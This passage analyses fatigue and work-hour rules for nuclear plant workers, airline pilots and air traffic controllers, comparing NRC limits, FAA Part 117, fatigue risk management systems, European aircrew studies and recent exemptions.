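The NEI instead proposed a "performance-based objective", an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter. The daily and weekly limits and the minimum breaks would have stayed. The proposal did not measure alertness or errors, so it was not a performance standard in the usual sense. It would have changed the consequence of exceeding the average. A plant would have entered the excess hours in its corrective action programme, its internal system for tracking and fixing problems, and reviewed them,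 but the average would not have been a hard limit.

A quarter is also a long averaging period. An average of 54 hours a week over thirteen weeks comes to 702 hours, enough for nine consecutive 72-hour weeks if the other four weeks total 54 hours.

The NRC accepted the 54-hour figure but made it a limit and shortened the averaging period. Since August 2011, under the NRC's *Alternative to Minimum Days Off Requirements* (2011), plants have been able to replace the minimum days off with a maximum weekly average of 54 hours per person, over periods of up to six weeks. The agency allowed plants to use the new average from April, before the rule was final, and gave the public 30 days to comment instead of the usual 75. Seven of the ten commenters supported the idea, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which liked having one requirement for everybody.

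Larry Lawson, a reactor operator, objected that the 2008 limits were meant to make plants hire more people, that plants would not do so unless it paid, and that the new option removed the pressure to hire. He also expected violations to bring only minor penalties. The NRC replied that the limits were meant to control fatigue, and that it had never told plants to do so by hiring. That fairly describes the rule's legal purpose but doesn't answer the economic point. If a plant has a fixed amount of work and everyone is already at the limit, raising the limit reduces the number of people it needs.

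Mark Callahan, another commenter, thought that compulsory days off could make fatigue worse. He wrote that once someone has adjusted to nights during an outage, a single day off disrupts their sleep and they need several days to recover. He also said that the rule had reduced his earnings. The NRC set his comment aside as outside the scope of the change. His argument depends on the worker having adjusted to sleeping by day, and for someone who hasn't, the day off is the first chance in a week to sleep at night.

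### What an average of 54 hours allows

For reactor operators on 12-hour shifts, the two options allow the same total, 324 hours in six weeks. The 54-hour average is stricter for maintenance workers, who could average up to 60 hours a week under the other option, and looser for guards, who could average only 48. It is also looser for anyone on 8-hour or 10-hour shifts. The NRC acknowledged that guards could work more hours, but expected greater flexibility and a better method of averaging to offset the extra fatigue, although few plants had yet tried such rosters.

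Arizona Public Service, which runs the Palo Verde plant, wanted to use both options for different groups. The NRC refused, partly because it had judged the options equivalent by assuming that everyone at a plant would be under the same one. A plant that could mix them might have kept its maintenance workers at 60 hours and raised its guards to 54.

A moving window is the better method of averaging. When a six-week period ends, the plant moves it forward by one week, so every week counts in six different averages. With fixed blocks, a plant could put the long weeks at the end of one block and the start of the next. For example, someone could work two 18-hour weeks and then four 72-hour weeks, which average 54 hours. Repeating those weeks in reverse order would give eight consecutive 72-hour weeks. The minimum days off, which plants average over separate shift cycles, allow the same pattern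 for reactor operators. A moving window allows at most four 72-hour weeks in a row, so in this respect the 2011 option is stricter than the minimum days off.

It still allows a very uneven roster:

72 + 72 + 72 + 36 + 36 + 36 = 324.

The Union of Concerned Scientists had assumed that people on 12-hour shifts would have to alternate between 60-hour and 48-hour weeks. The NRC corrected this with an example of a compliant six-week roster of 72, 72, 60, 48, 36 and 36 hours. If the pattern repeats, every six-week window has the same total, so the roster always complies.

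Lawson pointed out that the new option also allowed a single day off in 17. A day off on day 9 counts toward both the nine days ending with it and the nine beginning with it, so a person could work the eight days on either side. The NRC agreed that such a roster could cause cumulative fatigue. It had already written in its April 2011 proposal that a roster could meet the new limit and still be fatiguing, giving the examples of one day off in every nine and consistently working the maximum hours, which it said "would likely result in cumulative fatigue".

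The agency accepted the risk mainly because industry representatives said such rosters were improbable. They discussed a worker who has almost no hours left for two weeks after working four 72-hour weeks in a row, and argued that a plant couldn't run this way because some shifts would have nobody on them.

The need to fill shifts rules out this pattern only if everyone follows it at the same time. Suppose half the staff work 72-hour weeks while the other half work 36, and they swap every three weeks. A pair with one worker from each half then supplies 108 hours every week, the same as two people on steady 54-hour weeks, and no shift goes empty. The industry was probably right that such a roster would be rare, since staff may hate it and most plants use regular repeating schedules.

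The yearly review is unlikely to catch it either. Its hours check covers people who averaged more than 54 hours a week over the periods the plant uses for the limit. At a plant that has chosen the 54-hour option, nobody who complies can exceed that average. A person on the uneven roster averages exactly 54, so the review need not include them unless they had several waivers or a fatigue assessment.

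The remaining constraint is the scheduling objective in section 26.205(c), which the NRC relied on. The NRC endorsed guidance stating that plants must still prevent impairment however they arrange the hours. An inspector could therefore object to three 72-hour weeks in a row, but would have to argue that the schedule impaired workers, much as inspectors once had to argue about "very unusual circumstances".

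### Storms, a pandemic and Palisades

The limits are designed for conditions in which one crew can go home and another can arrive. Before a hurricane, plants keep staff on site to have relief crews throughout the storm. In September 2009, just before the limits took effect, the NRC told its staff that they could overlook violations immediately before and after a hurricane emergency if the plant met certain conditions and asked for a formal exemption.

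The NEI's 2010 petition asked for a permanent exception for disasters that prevent relief staff from reaching a plant. The NRC put this and other leftover requests into a separate rulemaking, which it abandoned in 2015. In 2020, Commissioner Wright voted to approve a staff recommendation to deny the petition without prejudice, which leaves the NEI free to ask again (Wright, 2020, *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*). He also complained about how long the matter had gone unresolved after the rulemaking ended.

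The NRC's web page *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements* describes a fast-track process, set up in March 2020, that let plants request temporary pandemic exemptions from the hour limits and required breaks and days off if they used other controls to manage fatigue. In November 2020 the NRC extended the process into 2021 and set out what new requests should include, such as why the pandemic still caused hardship and the exemptions' possible combined effects.

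The Palisades plant in Michigan received a narrower exemption in January 2026. According to PRIA's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* (2026), a summary by a website that tracks federal notices, certain chemistry, radiation-protection and maintenance staff could follow the outage rules for days off, but guards could not. The exemption was to last 60 days or until the plant connected to the grid, whichever came first.

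The exemption replaced the ordinary days off and the 54-hour average, but left the daily and weekly limits and the 10-hour break in place. Even so, a maintenance worker on 12-hour shifts could go from an average of 54 or 60 hours a week, depending on the option the plant had chosen, to 72.

In return, Palisades agreed to a two-week rest period over Christmas and New Year, when affected staff would average no more than 48 hours a week. It also agreed to return three project teams to normal limits early, between 25 January and 15 February. The rest period is a sensible precaution, but it isn't clear that two weeks of shorter hours would prepare staff for two months of long hours.

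### The 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and reduce unnecessary burdens. One result is the proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which the NRC published in June 2026. Most of it concerns security and drug testing, but it would also change the fatigue rules in several ways. The comment period closed on 27 July.

The largest change would be a standing exception for a "sequestration event", in which staff stay on site because of unavoidable outside conditions such as a storm, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure. For up to 60 days, the plant could replace the usual limits with looser ones modelled on the pandemic exemptions.

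| | Ordinary limits | Sequestration limits |
|---|---|---|
| Most hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Most hours in any 7 days | 72 | 86 |
| Minimum break between work periods | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Longer breaks | 34 hours in any 9 days | None specified |
| Most 12-hour shifts on consecutive days | 6 | 14 |
| Days off | 15 in six weeks for reactor operators on 12-hour shifts, or a 54-hour average | 6 in any 30 days |

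A requirement of six days off in every 30 would allow 24 shifts, or about 67 hours a week if each shift lasts 12 hours. Reactor operators may already average that much during an outage, but the change would make it legal for plants to schedule two weeks without a day off.

The NRC has a reasonable case for some rule of this kind. If a flood has closed the roads, nobody can go home, and supervisors would have to arrange individual waivers for a whole crew when they have little time to spare. People who sleep on site also lose none of their break to travel. The existing exception for declared emergencies has no hour limits, whereas this one would keep the daily maximum and the 10-hour break.

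The plant would decide when a sequestration event had begun. It would have to record its reasons but, unlike in the pandemic, would not need to ask the NRC first unless it wanted more than 60 days. Hours worked under the exception would not require waivers, so waiver counts would not include them.

The proposal would also end the annual report on fatigue. The eCFR's *§ 26.203 General provisions* requires each plant to tell the NRC how many times it waived each limit, separately for outages and normal running, and how the waivers were distributed among individuals. In 2000, NRC staff found that the NEI's averages did not show this distribution.

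The NRC argues that the reports are no longer worth the effort. It says that plants have issued limited numbers of waivers, with a downward trend since 2009, and takes this as evidence that the limits have reduced fatigue. It gives no counts with this explanation. A large fall is plausible because many plants approved deviations freely under the old guidelines and the grounds for a waiver are now much narrower.

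Routine exceptions were the main failure of the old guidelines, and the low waiver counts are good evidence that they have stopped. The counts are much weaker evidence of how tired people are, because they measure how often plants exceed the limits and would be just as low if many people worked exhausting rosters within them. The rule forbids a plant to infer that a worker is fit merely from compliance with the limits, and the same caution should apply to the whole industry.

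Plants would still have to keep the records for at least three years and show them to inspectors on request, so an inspector could check one plant's waivers as before. Comparing plants or noticing a slow rise in waivers across the industry would be harder, because someone would first have to collect the figures. The change would save some paperwork, but probably not much, since plants would still record every waiver and carry out the yearly review.

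Another change would let supervisors assess tired staff by video, either before granting a waiver or when someone appears impaired. A trained person in the room would watch for signs the camera might miss. This would help plants that have no qualified supervisor on site overnight. But a remote supervisor may know the worker less well and may rely on the observations of a colleague who wants the job finished.

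In March 2026 the NRC issued a final rule for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, which already allows video assessment at plants licensed under it. The eCFR's *§ 26.202 General provisions for facilities licensed under 10 CFR part 53* also requires those plants to file the annual fatigue report. The June proposal would delete that requirement three months after the NRC adopted it.

A separate proposal from May 2026, Part 57, covers microreactors and other designs with comparably low risks. PRIA gives 15 June as the deadline for comments. Pillsbury's *NRC Fitness for Duty Requirements*, a law firm's summary, describes three choices for reactor owners: follow the existing rules, adopt a more flexible set written for small crews and remote sites, or design their own fitness-for-duty programme, which would have to cover fatigue.

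An owner could design its own programme only if it showed either that the reactor needs no human action to keep the radiation dose from an accident within 1 rem (10 millisieverts), or that no credible mistake by operating or maintenance staff could push the dose above that level. The NRC would also have to be satisfied that the programme suited the plant's risks and that the owner would carry it out effectively.

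This lets engineers estimate the radiation dose from an accident in which the crew does nothing or makes a mistake, instead of measuring alertness. If the estimate is right, a tired worker at such a reactor can do only limited harm to the public, so strict hour limits prevent less harm. The argument depends on whether the engineers have considered every credible mistake, including those workers make at the end of a fourteenth consecutive shift.

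## Airline pilots: fixed duty limits with an approved alternative

The United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires every member state to set fixed limits on airline pilots' hours. A state may also let an airline exceed those limits under a fatigue risk management system (FRMS) if the regulator approves the system and the airline shows that its flights will be at least as safe as they would be within the limits. ICAO gives states the same choice for air traffic controllers.

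The evidence behind an approved FRMS matters much more than the evidence behind a nuclear plant's waiver, because an FRMS can replace the fixed limits on a whole route or fleet for years, while a waiver covers one worker on one occasion.

ICAO lets each state set its own flight and duty limits, and tells states that neither its standards nor science can identify the "correct" ones, so choosing them requires a risk assessment. Limits differ even between neighbouring countries. Transport Canada lets pilots fly up to 112 hours in 28 days, while the American maximum is 100. But the longest duty for an ordinary two-pilot crew is 13 hours in Canada and 14 in the United States.

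The *Fatigue Management Guide for Airline Operators* (2015), published jointly by ICAO, the airlines' trade association (IATA) and the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), explains the standards. Where a state offers the alternative, a fatigue risk management system (FRMS), an airline can keep all its flights within the fixed limits, put them all under an FRMS, or use an FRMS for some and the limits for the rest. States don't have to offer it, and ICAO advises them not to unless they have sound fixed limits and enough trained inspectors, because a badly supervised FRMS could make flying less safe.

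### One duty under the American limits

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) created the current American limits, known as Part 117, which have applied to passenger airlines since January 2014. Part 117 limits the flight duty period, which starts when a pilot has to report for work and ends when the aircraft parks after the last flight. The maximum depends on the time of day and the number of flights, since every flight adds a take-off and a landing, the most demanding parts of the job.

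These are some of the limits for a crew without extra pilots, from the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*. The start time is the time on the pilot's body clock.

| Duty starts | Most hours with 1 flight | Most hours with 4 flights | Most hours with 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3.59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 to 5.59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 6 to 6.59 a.m. | 13 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7 to 11.59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
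| 5 to 9.59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 11 to 11.59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Two pilots who report at 6.30 a.m. for four flights may be on duty for 12 hours and fly for up to nine of them. They must park the aircraft by 6.30 p.m. If they reported at 11.30 p.m. instead, they could be on duty for nine hours and fly for up to eight. The duty limit is half an hour shorter for pilots who haven't adjusted to the local time zone.

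If fog delays the last flight before it takes off, the captain and the airline can agree to extend the duty by up to two hours, to 8.30 p.m. A pilot can have only one extension of more than 30 minutes before the next long rest, and the airline must report it to the FAA within ten days. If the delay happens in the air, the crew may stay on duty for as long as they need to land safely.

The pilots must then have at least ten hours off, counted from when the airline releases them, including the chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours. If their hotel is an hour and a quarter away each way, a ten-hour break would leave only seven and a half hours there, so the airline would have to extend it to ten and a half. American reactor operators also get ten hours, but their rule doesn't require extra time for a long journey.

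The rule still doesn't require the break to come at a good time for sleep. With a one-hour journey each way, the pilots in the example have from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. to sleep, and most people find it hard to fall asleep in the few hours before their usual bedtime.

Other limits address cumulative fatigue. A pilot may have at most 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days and 190 in any 28, and must have 30 consecutive hours free in any seven days. These limits allow five 12-hour duties in seven days but only 15 in 28 days. The 28-day limit averages 47.5 hours a week, compared with 54 for reactor operators, though it excludes days of training or office work. Airlines count these periods hour by hour, so they can't schedule long weeks on either side of a boundary between periods, as a nuclear plant can by arranging its days off.

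The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* counts a pilot's flying for every airline towards its cumulative limits. Part 117 also limits pilots to three consecutive duties that run into the circadian low, or five if they can rest for at least two hours in a proper place to sleep during each one.

The table sets detailed limits, but a pilot who slept badly can still be within them. Part 117 also sets a performance standard. Pilots must report for duty rested and declare themselves fit before each flight, and an airline can't let anyone who reports being too tired continue. The FAA had also proposed that airlines assess their pilots for fatigue, but dropped the idea as too costly or impractical. Detecting fatigue therefore depends mainly on pilots' own judgement, which becomes less reliable after many short nights.

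The FAA excluded cargo airlines from the rule, although it described the causes of fatigue as universal. It estimated that covering them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo accident would be worth between $20 million and $33 million. Cargo pilots get just as tired flying at night, but preventing an accident is valued lower because fewer people are on board. The rule would have had to prevent roughly nine to fifteen such accidents to pay for itself. Even for passenger flights, the FAA's main estimate of benefits, $376 million, was slightly below the estimated cost of $390 million, and the agency relied on benefits it couldn't quantify to make up the difference.

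### How an airline runs an FRMS

An American airline needs a fatigue risk management system to exceed any of these limits, and the system must provide "at least an equivalent level of safety against fatigue-related accidents or incidents". The system begins with a written policy that names the flights covered and commits management to paying for it. IATA, ICAO and IFALPA recommend that a committee of managers, schedulers and crew members run the system, with scientific and medical advice.

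The airline then collects data at three stages. Before anyone flies a roster, schedulers look for likely problems using past experience, sleep research and computer models. During operations, the airline surveys crews and compares planned and actual hours. On flights where it expects more fatigue, it may also ask pilots to keep sleep diaries, wear a wrist device that estimates sleep from movement, take a short reaction-time test and rate their sleepiness. After an incident or a fatigue report, investigators work out whether tiredness contributed and how the airline could have reduced it.

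NASA's studies of three types of crew showed that the causes of fatigue differ from one kind of flying to another. Pilots on short daytime flights worked the longest days and had the shortest breaks, but slept at night. Night cargo pilots had the shortest duties and longer breaks, but slept poorly by day and flew when their bodies were least alert. Long-haul pilots averaged 10 hours of duty followed by 25 hours of rest, yet were awake for an average of 20.6 hours on the days they flew. Judged by duty hours alone, the night cargo crews would have seemed to have the easiest job.

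The models estimate fatigue from sleep, time awake and the body clock. Scientists fit a model to one set of measurements, such as those from a laboratory experiment, and then test its predictions in a different setting. An airline should therefore ask whether anyone has tested a model on flights like its own. According to IATA, ICAO and IFALPA, the models available in 2015 could predict a group's average fatigue, but not an individual's fatigue or the risk of an accident. They also left out workload, stress, caffeine and the quality of rest facilities. They were most reliable for comparing rosters, so a scheduler could use a model to find the more tiring of two rosters but not to prove that the other was safe.

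The airline also chooses safety indicators and agrees targets for them with the regulator. The guide's examples include:

- crews exceed the longest scheduled duty, such as 13 hours, on no more than 5 per cent of days in any 28;
- no trip has a sick-call rate more than 25 per cent above the average;
- by the fourth month of a new operation, voluntary fatigue reports are low and stable, or clearly falling;
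- ultra-long flights under the FRMS produce no more fatigue reports than long-haul flights under the fixed limits.

An airline can calculate the first from its records. The last two depend on pilots continuing to file reports. The number of reports may fall because crews are sleeping better, or because they no longer believe anyone reads them. The guide recommends several indicators for each operation, partly because no single measure captures fatigue. Air New Zealand, for example, repeatedly surveyed its pilots between 1993 and 2006 and found that a falling share experienced duty-related fatigue at least once a week. A survey of all pilots gives a better picture than voluntary reports, though it still relies on self-assessment.

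Before full approval, the airline runs a trial and reports the results to the regulator. ICAO introduced this step to stop regulators from approving a system based only on its manual. The airline must also propose its own maximum duty and minimum rest periods. If its data show that these limits are too lax, the regulator must order the airline to tighten them. The regulator can approve looser limits only after examining the airline's evidence.

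For serious failings, the regulator can withdraw approval, and the airline then has to return to the fixed limits. This is expensive for an airline that has built a route around longer duties. Canada, for instance, permits ultra-long-range flights only under an FRMS, so an airline that lost its approval there would have to stop flying those routes.

### Testing for equivalent safety

Accidents are too rare for an airline to show equivalent safety by counting them, so it has to compare something easier to measure, such as sleep. *Preparing Safety Cases for Operating Outside Prescriptive Fatigue Risk Management Regulations* (Gander, Mangie and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety case that the FAA accepted. Delta Air Lines paid for the research and employed two of the six authors.

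The case concerned long flights with three pilots, who take turns to sleep. Part 117 requires the pilot who will land the aircraft to have two consecutive hours available for rest in the second half of the duty. On the shorter of these flights, the rule had the unintended effect of forcing that pilot to take the last of the three breaks. The airline's landing pilots had usually taken the middle break, which fell between two meal services and was quieter. The airline asked to let them choose either break, provided it lasted at least a third of the total rest time and no less than an hour and 45 minutes.

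Gander and colleagues examined 4,151 flights scheduled for April 2014. Of these, 1,537 could legally have flown with two pilots and no rest break, so any sleep on them was extra. For most of the others, the researchers compared the timing of the breaks with the pilots' likely body-clock time. The last break was sometimes the worse choice, for example when it fell in the morning. But on 329 flights that landed during the circadian low, the last break always offered a reasonable chance of sleep, while the middle one could come too early in the evening, so the argument relied on pilots choosing a suitable break.

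The researchers also estimated how long the landing pilot would have been awake at the start of the descent. On the longest flight, of nearly 12 hours, a pilot who took the middle break would have been awake for just over four hours, and one who took the last break for 50 minutes. Both were well below the ten hours or more that the rules accept for some two-pilot crews.

The FAA wanted new data, so it suspended the rule on some flights to let landing pilots choose their break. Pilots filled in 280 short surveys about their sleep and how tired they felt at the start of the descent. Of the 138 landing pilots, 130 had taken the middle break. The surveys showed no significant difference between the two breaks in sleep length, sleep quality or fatigue.

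A failure to find a difference doesn't show that two things are the same, since a small or noisy study could easily miss one. The FAA therefore asked for an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The researchers choose a margin δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They start by assuming that the true difference d is at least that large in one direction or the other:

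d ≤ −δ or d ≥ δ.

They can claim equivalence only if the data reject both possibilities. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for each, this means the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for d must lie between −δ and δ.

The FAA suggested setting the margin as a proportion of total sleep. The researchers had previously proposed a margin of 30 minutes for ultra-long flights, which was about 15 per cent of the roughly 201 minutes that pilots slept on them. Pilots in the survey slept for an average of 85 minutes in the last break, so the same proportion gave a margin of 13 minutes. The 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from −7 to +8 minutes, which was within the margin, so the breaks passed.

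They would have passed with any margin above eight minutes, so the result didn't depend on the exact figure of 13. But Gander and colleagues acknowledge that no data existed to show how much lost sleep would matter when a pilot slept for only about 85 minutes. They also warn that the sleep times clustered in two groups instead of following the bell-shaped distribution that the test assumes.

Another problem is that the survey mostly compared landing pilots who took the middle break with monitoring pilots who took the last one. Of the 137 pilots who took the middle break, 130 landed the aircraft, while 135 of the 143 who took the last break monitored the landing. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well landing pilots would have slept in the last break, which the rule required them to take.

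The FAA approved the change in 2014. The decision was reasonable because the change was small, restored what pilots had done before the rule, and came with continued monitoring. But the test showed only that two groups reported similar amounts of sleep, whereas Part 117 requires equivalent safety against accidents and incidents. An airline that wanted to extend duties from 14 hours to 16 would need much stronger evidence that its measure of sleep or alertness predicted safe flying.

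The FAA requires a safety case like this for every operation outside the limits. ICAO's standards are less strict, and let regulators approve minor variations in exceptional circumstances based on the airline's risk assessment, without a full FRMS. European regulators use this option. Gander and colleagues point out that several such variations together can create a risk that is hard to assess.

### Do the European limits work?

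An FRMS only has to be as safe as the fixed limits, so weak limits allow a weak FRMS. When the European Union adopted its current limits in 2014, it told the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to monitor whether the limits kept crews alert.

*A Large-Scale European Union Study of Aircrew Fatigue* reported results from the first review, in which 392 pilots and cabin crew kept diaries and wore sleep monitors for two weeks. They also rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 at the start of each descent, and a rating of 7 or more counted as high fatigue. The probability of high fatigue was 0.41 on night duties longer than 10 hours and 0.32 on shorter night duties.

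The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the official report as finding no significant difference in fatigue between long and short night duties, and concluding that the rules did not fully reflect the high fatigue on both. The EU rules had required extra fatigue management only for night duties longer than 10 hours, so a nine-hour night duty was exempt despite a roughly one-in-three chance of high fatigue. The strongest predictors of high fatigue were how far the duty ran into the circadian low and how little the crew member had slept beforehand. EASA concluded that fixed limits alone could not prevent high fatigue on night flights.

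A regulator could adapt fixed limits to night work by setting lower limits for nights, as the FAA's table does, or by restricting consecutive nights. But even a short duty at 4 a.m. runs against the body clock, and limiting its length can't change that. The EU extended its requirement for fatigue management to all night duties and late arrivals.

A second review examined long daytime duties, jet lag, duties with many flights, and standby, when crew wait at home for a call to work. More than 220 crew members at eight airlines took part, according to a July 2025 press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members*. The research team concluded that the limits were largely effective and that duty length was the strongest predictor of fatigue.

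Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) found in *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)* that the probability of high fatigue rose with both the length of the duty and the number of flights, with no clear threshold for airlines or the regulator to aim at. It reached nearly 0.7 on overnight duties of more than 11 hours flown by crews who might not have adjusted to local time, mainly on flights home from the Americas and the Caribbean. This estimate is based on few observations, so the true figure could be quite different.

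They also examined a rule that crew called in from standby must not have been awake for more than 18 hours by the end of their duty. High fatigue was fairly uncommon in this group, which suggests the rule could be working. But fatigue was more closely related to how much people had slept than to how long they had been awake, so the rule may not protect those who slept too little.

The team recommended keeping the 18-hour cap while giving crews more chance to sleep before long duties. It wanted airlines to apply fatigue management to all duties of ten hours or more, day or night. It also proposed wider use of controlled rest, in which one pilot takes a short nap in the cockpit while another flies. Airlines currently treat this as a response to unexpected tiredness, but the team thought crews could also use it when they expect to be tired.

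Roelen and colleagues call the basic design of the limits "sound" because fatigue increased with the factors the limits restrict. This supports lowering the limit as the number of flights increases, but it doesn't show that any particular limit is right. Nearly everyone in the study worked under the limits, so there was no comparison group to show how tired crews would have been without them. The results also depend heavily on self-rated sleepiness.

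The European approach now combines fixed limits with fatigue management within those limits, which differs from using an FRMS to exceed them. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* describes the limits as a common baseline. In February 2026, the agency proposed updated limits for air taxis and some other operations.

### An alternative to the limits, or a way around them?

The best argument for an FRMS is that it deals with the fatigue crews actually experience on a particular route. A national limit has to suit thousands of different flights and will sometimes be wrong for one of them, as with the rest breaks on three-pilot flights. An airline that measures its crews' sleep may find such mistakes, as well as legal rosters that are exhausting.

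Pilots' unions have generally accepted FRMS as an addition to fixed limits and resisted it as a replacement. They fear that an airline will use it to get longer duties approved, since the airline gains from longer duties and also proposes the limits, chooses many of the indicators and collects the data. ICAO responded with a standard that requires every FRMS to set maximum duties and minimum rest. IATA, ICAO and IFALPA explain that this requirement addresses concern about unconstrained hours "under the guise of an FRMS".

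The pilots' federation helped to write that guide, so its members evidently see some value in the approach. Crews also have some power over it, because the airline depends on them for data and, according to the guide, an FRMS will fail if they stop taking part. But a pilot who expects to be punished for reporting fatigue has good reason not to report it, and that silence will make the airline's figures look better.

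Much also depends on the regulator's expertise. For the rest breaks, the FAA asked first for a survey and then for an equivalence test. A regulator without scientific staff would probably have accepted the airline's original argument, and might accept a much weaker one next time. Fixed limits are the safer choice for such a regulator, even if they are less precise.

### India's pilot shortage in late 2025

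Regulators can also relax fixed limits, as happened in India. The country's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), introduced stricter rules for pilots in two stages, in July and November 2025. The rules raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48, cut the maximum number of night landings from six a week to two, and extended the official night by an hour, to 6 a.m.

In early December IndiGo, which carried more than 60 per cent of India's domestic passengers, ran short of available pilots. It cancelled thousands of flights over about a week, including more than 1,000 on 5 December. That day the DGCA exempted the airline from some of the night-duty rules until 10 February 2026. It also withdrew, for all airlines, an instruction not to count a pilot's leave as weekly rest. The government later ordered IndiGo to reduce its schedule by 10 per cent.

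IndiGo first blamed technical faults, bad weather, congestion, its new winter timetable and the pilot rules. It then admitted that it had misjudged how many pilots it would need under the rules. The Federation of Indian Pilots blamed a hiring freeze and a long-standing policy of keeping staff numbers low. It pointed out that airlines had had almost two years to prepare, because the DGCA had published the rules in January 2024. Another pilots' association objected that the exemption put passengers at risk.

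The two explanations are mostly compatible. If every crew was making the six night landings a week that the old rules allowed, an airline with 600 such landings a week would have needed at least 100 crews before the change and 300 after it. IndiGo's pilots would not all have been at the old limit, but an airline with many late flights was bound to need more pilots. Other Indian airlines worked under the same rules with far less disruption, which supports the pilots' view that better planning could have prevented IndiGo's.

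The DGCA granted the exemption to get flights running again. Under ICAO's standards, a variation from fixed limits must be at least as safe as the limits. Returning to looser night rules could meet that test only if the airline added other protection, or if the stricter rules had made no difference to safety.

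## Air traffic controllers: fixed rest in the United States, provider-set rosters in Europe

American air traffic controllers have a fixed minimum rest between shifts. Most of them work for the FAA, which both runs and regulates the service and negotiates their schedules with a union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). European law instead requires each air traffic service provider to set its own limits on duty and rest.

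Controllers watch radar screens or runways, predict where each aircraft will go, and tell pilots to turn, climb or wait if two aircraft are likely to come too close. At a busy airport by day they give instructions almost constantly, so the job isn't pure oversight. It is much closer to pure oversight at night, when traffic drops and one controller often covers several colleagues' positions. That controller may see nothing unusual for hours and then have seconds to act.

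Controllers are also there to catch other people's mistakes. In January 2023 an airliner at New York's JFK airport nearly caused a fatal accident when its pilot ignored an instruction to wait before crossing a runway and the controller didn't notice. Even experienced controllers can miss up to 10 per cent of potential conflicts between aircraft.

American controllers normally take a break after two hours at their position, which limits the vigilance decrement but comes too late to prevent it.

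### A working week of less than four days

In 2011, after several controllers fell asleep on duty, the FAA stopped scheduling controllers alone on most night shifts and required at least nine hours off before a day shift. The minimum time off before a midnight shift stayed at eight hours.

Both minimums allowed a popular roster of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and a midnight shift, known as the 2-2-1 or "rattler". In a report described in the Associated Press' *FAA air traffic controllers still at risk* (2014), the National Research Council expressed astonishment that the FAA still permitted such schedules three years after the incidents.

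The table compares a typical week with the minimums that have applied since January 2025. The start times come from the National Academies' *Facility Staffing and Safety* (2025).

| Shift | Hours | Time off beforehand | Old minimum | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.30 to 9.30 p.m. | Weekend | Met | Met |
| Tuesday | 1.30 to 9.30 p.m. | 16 hours | Met | Met |
| Wednesday | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 9.5 hours | Met (9 hours) | **Half an hour short** (10 hours) |
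| Thursday | 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. | 16 hours | Met | Met |
| Thursday night | 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 8 hours | Met (8 hours) | **Four hours short** (12 hours) |

The controller finishes at 7 a.m. on Friday and doesn't return until Monday afternoon, 78.5 hours later. If the midnight shift moved to Friday night, the weekend would shrink to 54.5 hours. Under this roster, controllers also share the midnight shifts, so nobody has to work nights permanently.

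This schedule leaves controllers very tired on Thursday night. The 8-hour break before the midnight shift allows about five hours of sleep at best, and it runs from mid-afternoon to late evening, when the body clock makes sleep harder. NASA found in 2012 that controllers slept for an average of 3.25 hours in such breaks. In an earlier study of 95 volunteers at the Miami control centre, the average before the midnight shift was 2.4 hours.

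### What the fatigue panel found

After several near collisions on runways, the FAA asked three sleep scientists in December 2023 to review controllers' fatigue. They were Erin Flynn-Evans of NASA, Charles Czeisler of Harvard Medical School and Mark Rosekind, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA published their report, *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, in April 2024.

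The panel found that the rattler was still common. On an average day in January 2024, 487 of the 703 controllers who worked an overnight shift had already worked a day shift that same day.

It also analysed records from the first ten weeks of 2024 for 10,363 controllers. Most shifts complied with the rest rules, but 562 morning shifts followed a break of less than nine hours, about 1 per cent of the total, and 148 midnight shifts followed a same-day break of less than eight hours. One controller apparently had only 50 minutes between two 8-hour shifts, and another worked on all 70 days.

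The panel called this analysis exploratory. The records showed what people had worked but not why, and some of the short breaks may have involved training or office work instead of directing aircraft. But such work still keeps people awake, and the panel wanted the rest rules to cover it.

The evidence on safety came mostly from surveys. In NASA's survey, 18 per cent of controllers reported an operational event, such as an error, in the previous year. Of that group, 56 per cent thought fatigue had contributed, so about 10 per cent of all respondents reported an event that they linked to fatigue. Respondents may have blamed fatigue for mistakes that had other causes, or may not have recognised its effects. The panel knew of no error or accident linked to the breaches it had found in the 2024 records.

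The FAA had some scientific support for keeping the rattler. Several of its own studies had found the roster no worse than the alternatives, or even better on some measures. But the panel pointed out that those alternatives were also exhausting. A 1973 study, for example, had compared the rattler with five consecutive night shifts. The studies therefore didn't show that the rattler was safe or that no better roster existed.

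Its popularity was also less certain than people assumed. In a large FAA survey from 1999 and 2000, 86.5 per cent of respondents named fatigue or sleep problems as a disadvantage of their shift system. Many said they would prefer to stay on the same shift for weeks or months at a time. But the survey was almost 25 years old, so the panel recommended a new one.

Two controllers on a quiet night shift might informally take turns to rest, but if one called in sick, the other could be left without a proper break. The FAA's order prohibited sleep while a controller had assigned duties, which could discourage people from napping even on a break. The panel recommended a guaranteed minimum length for rest breaks and clearer rules on sleeping during them.

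Controllers can also declare themselves too tired to direct traffic. This works as a performance standard alongside the fixed limits, but a controller working alone at 3 a.m. may have nobody to take over. A committee could reject a fatigue report if it decided that the controller had known, or should have known, about a breach of the rules. The panel thought this might deter people from speaking up.

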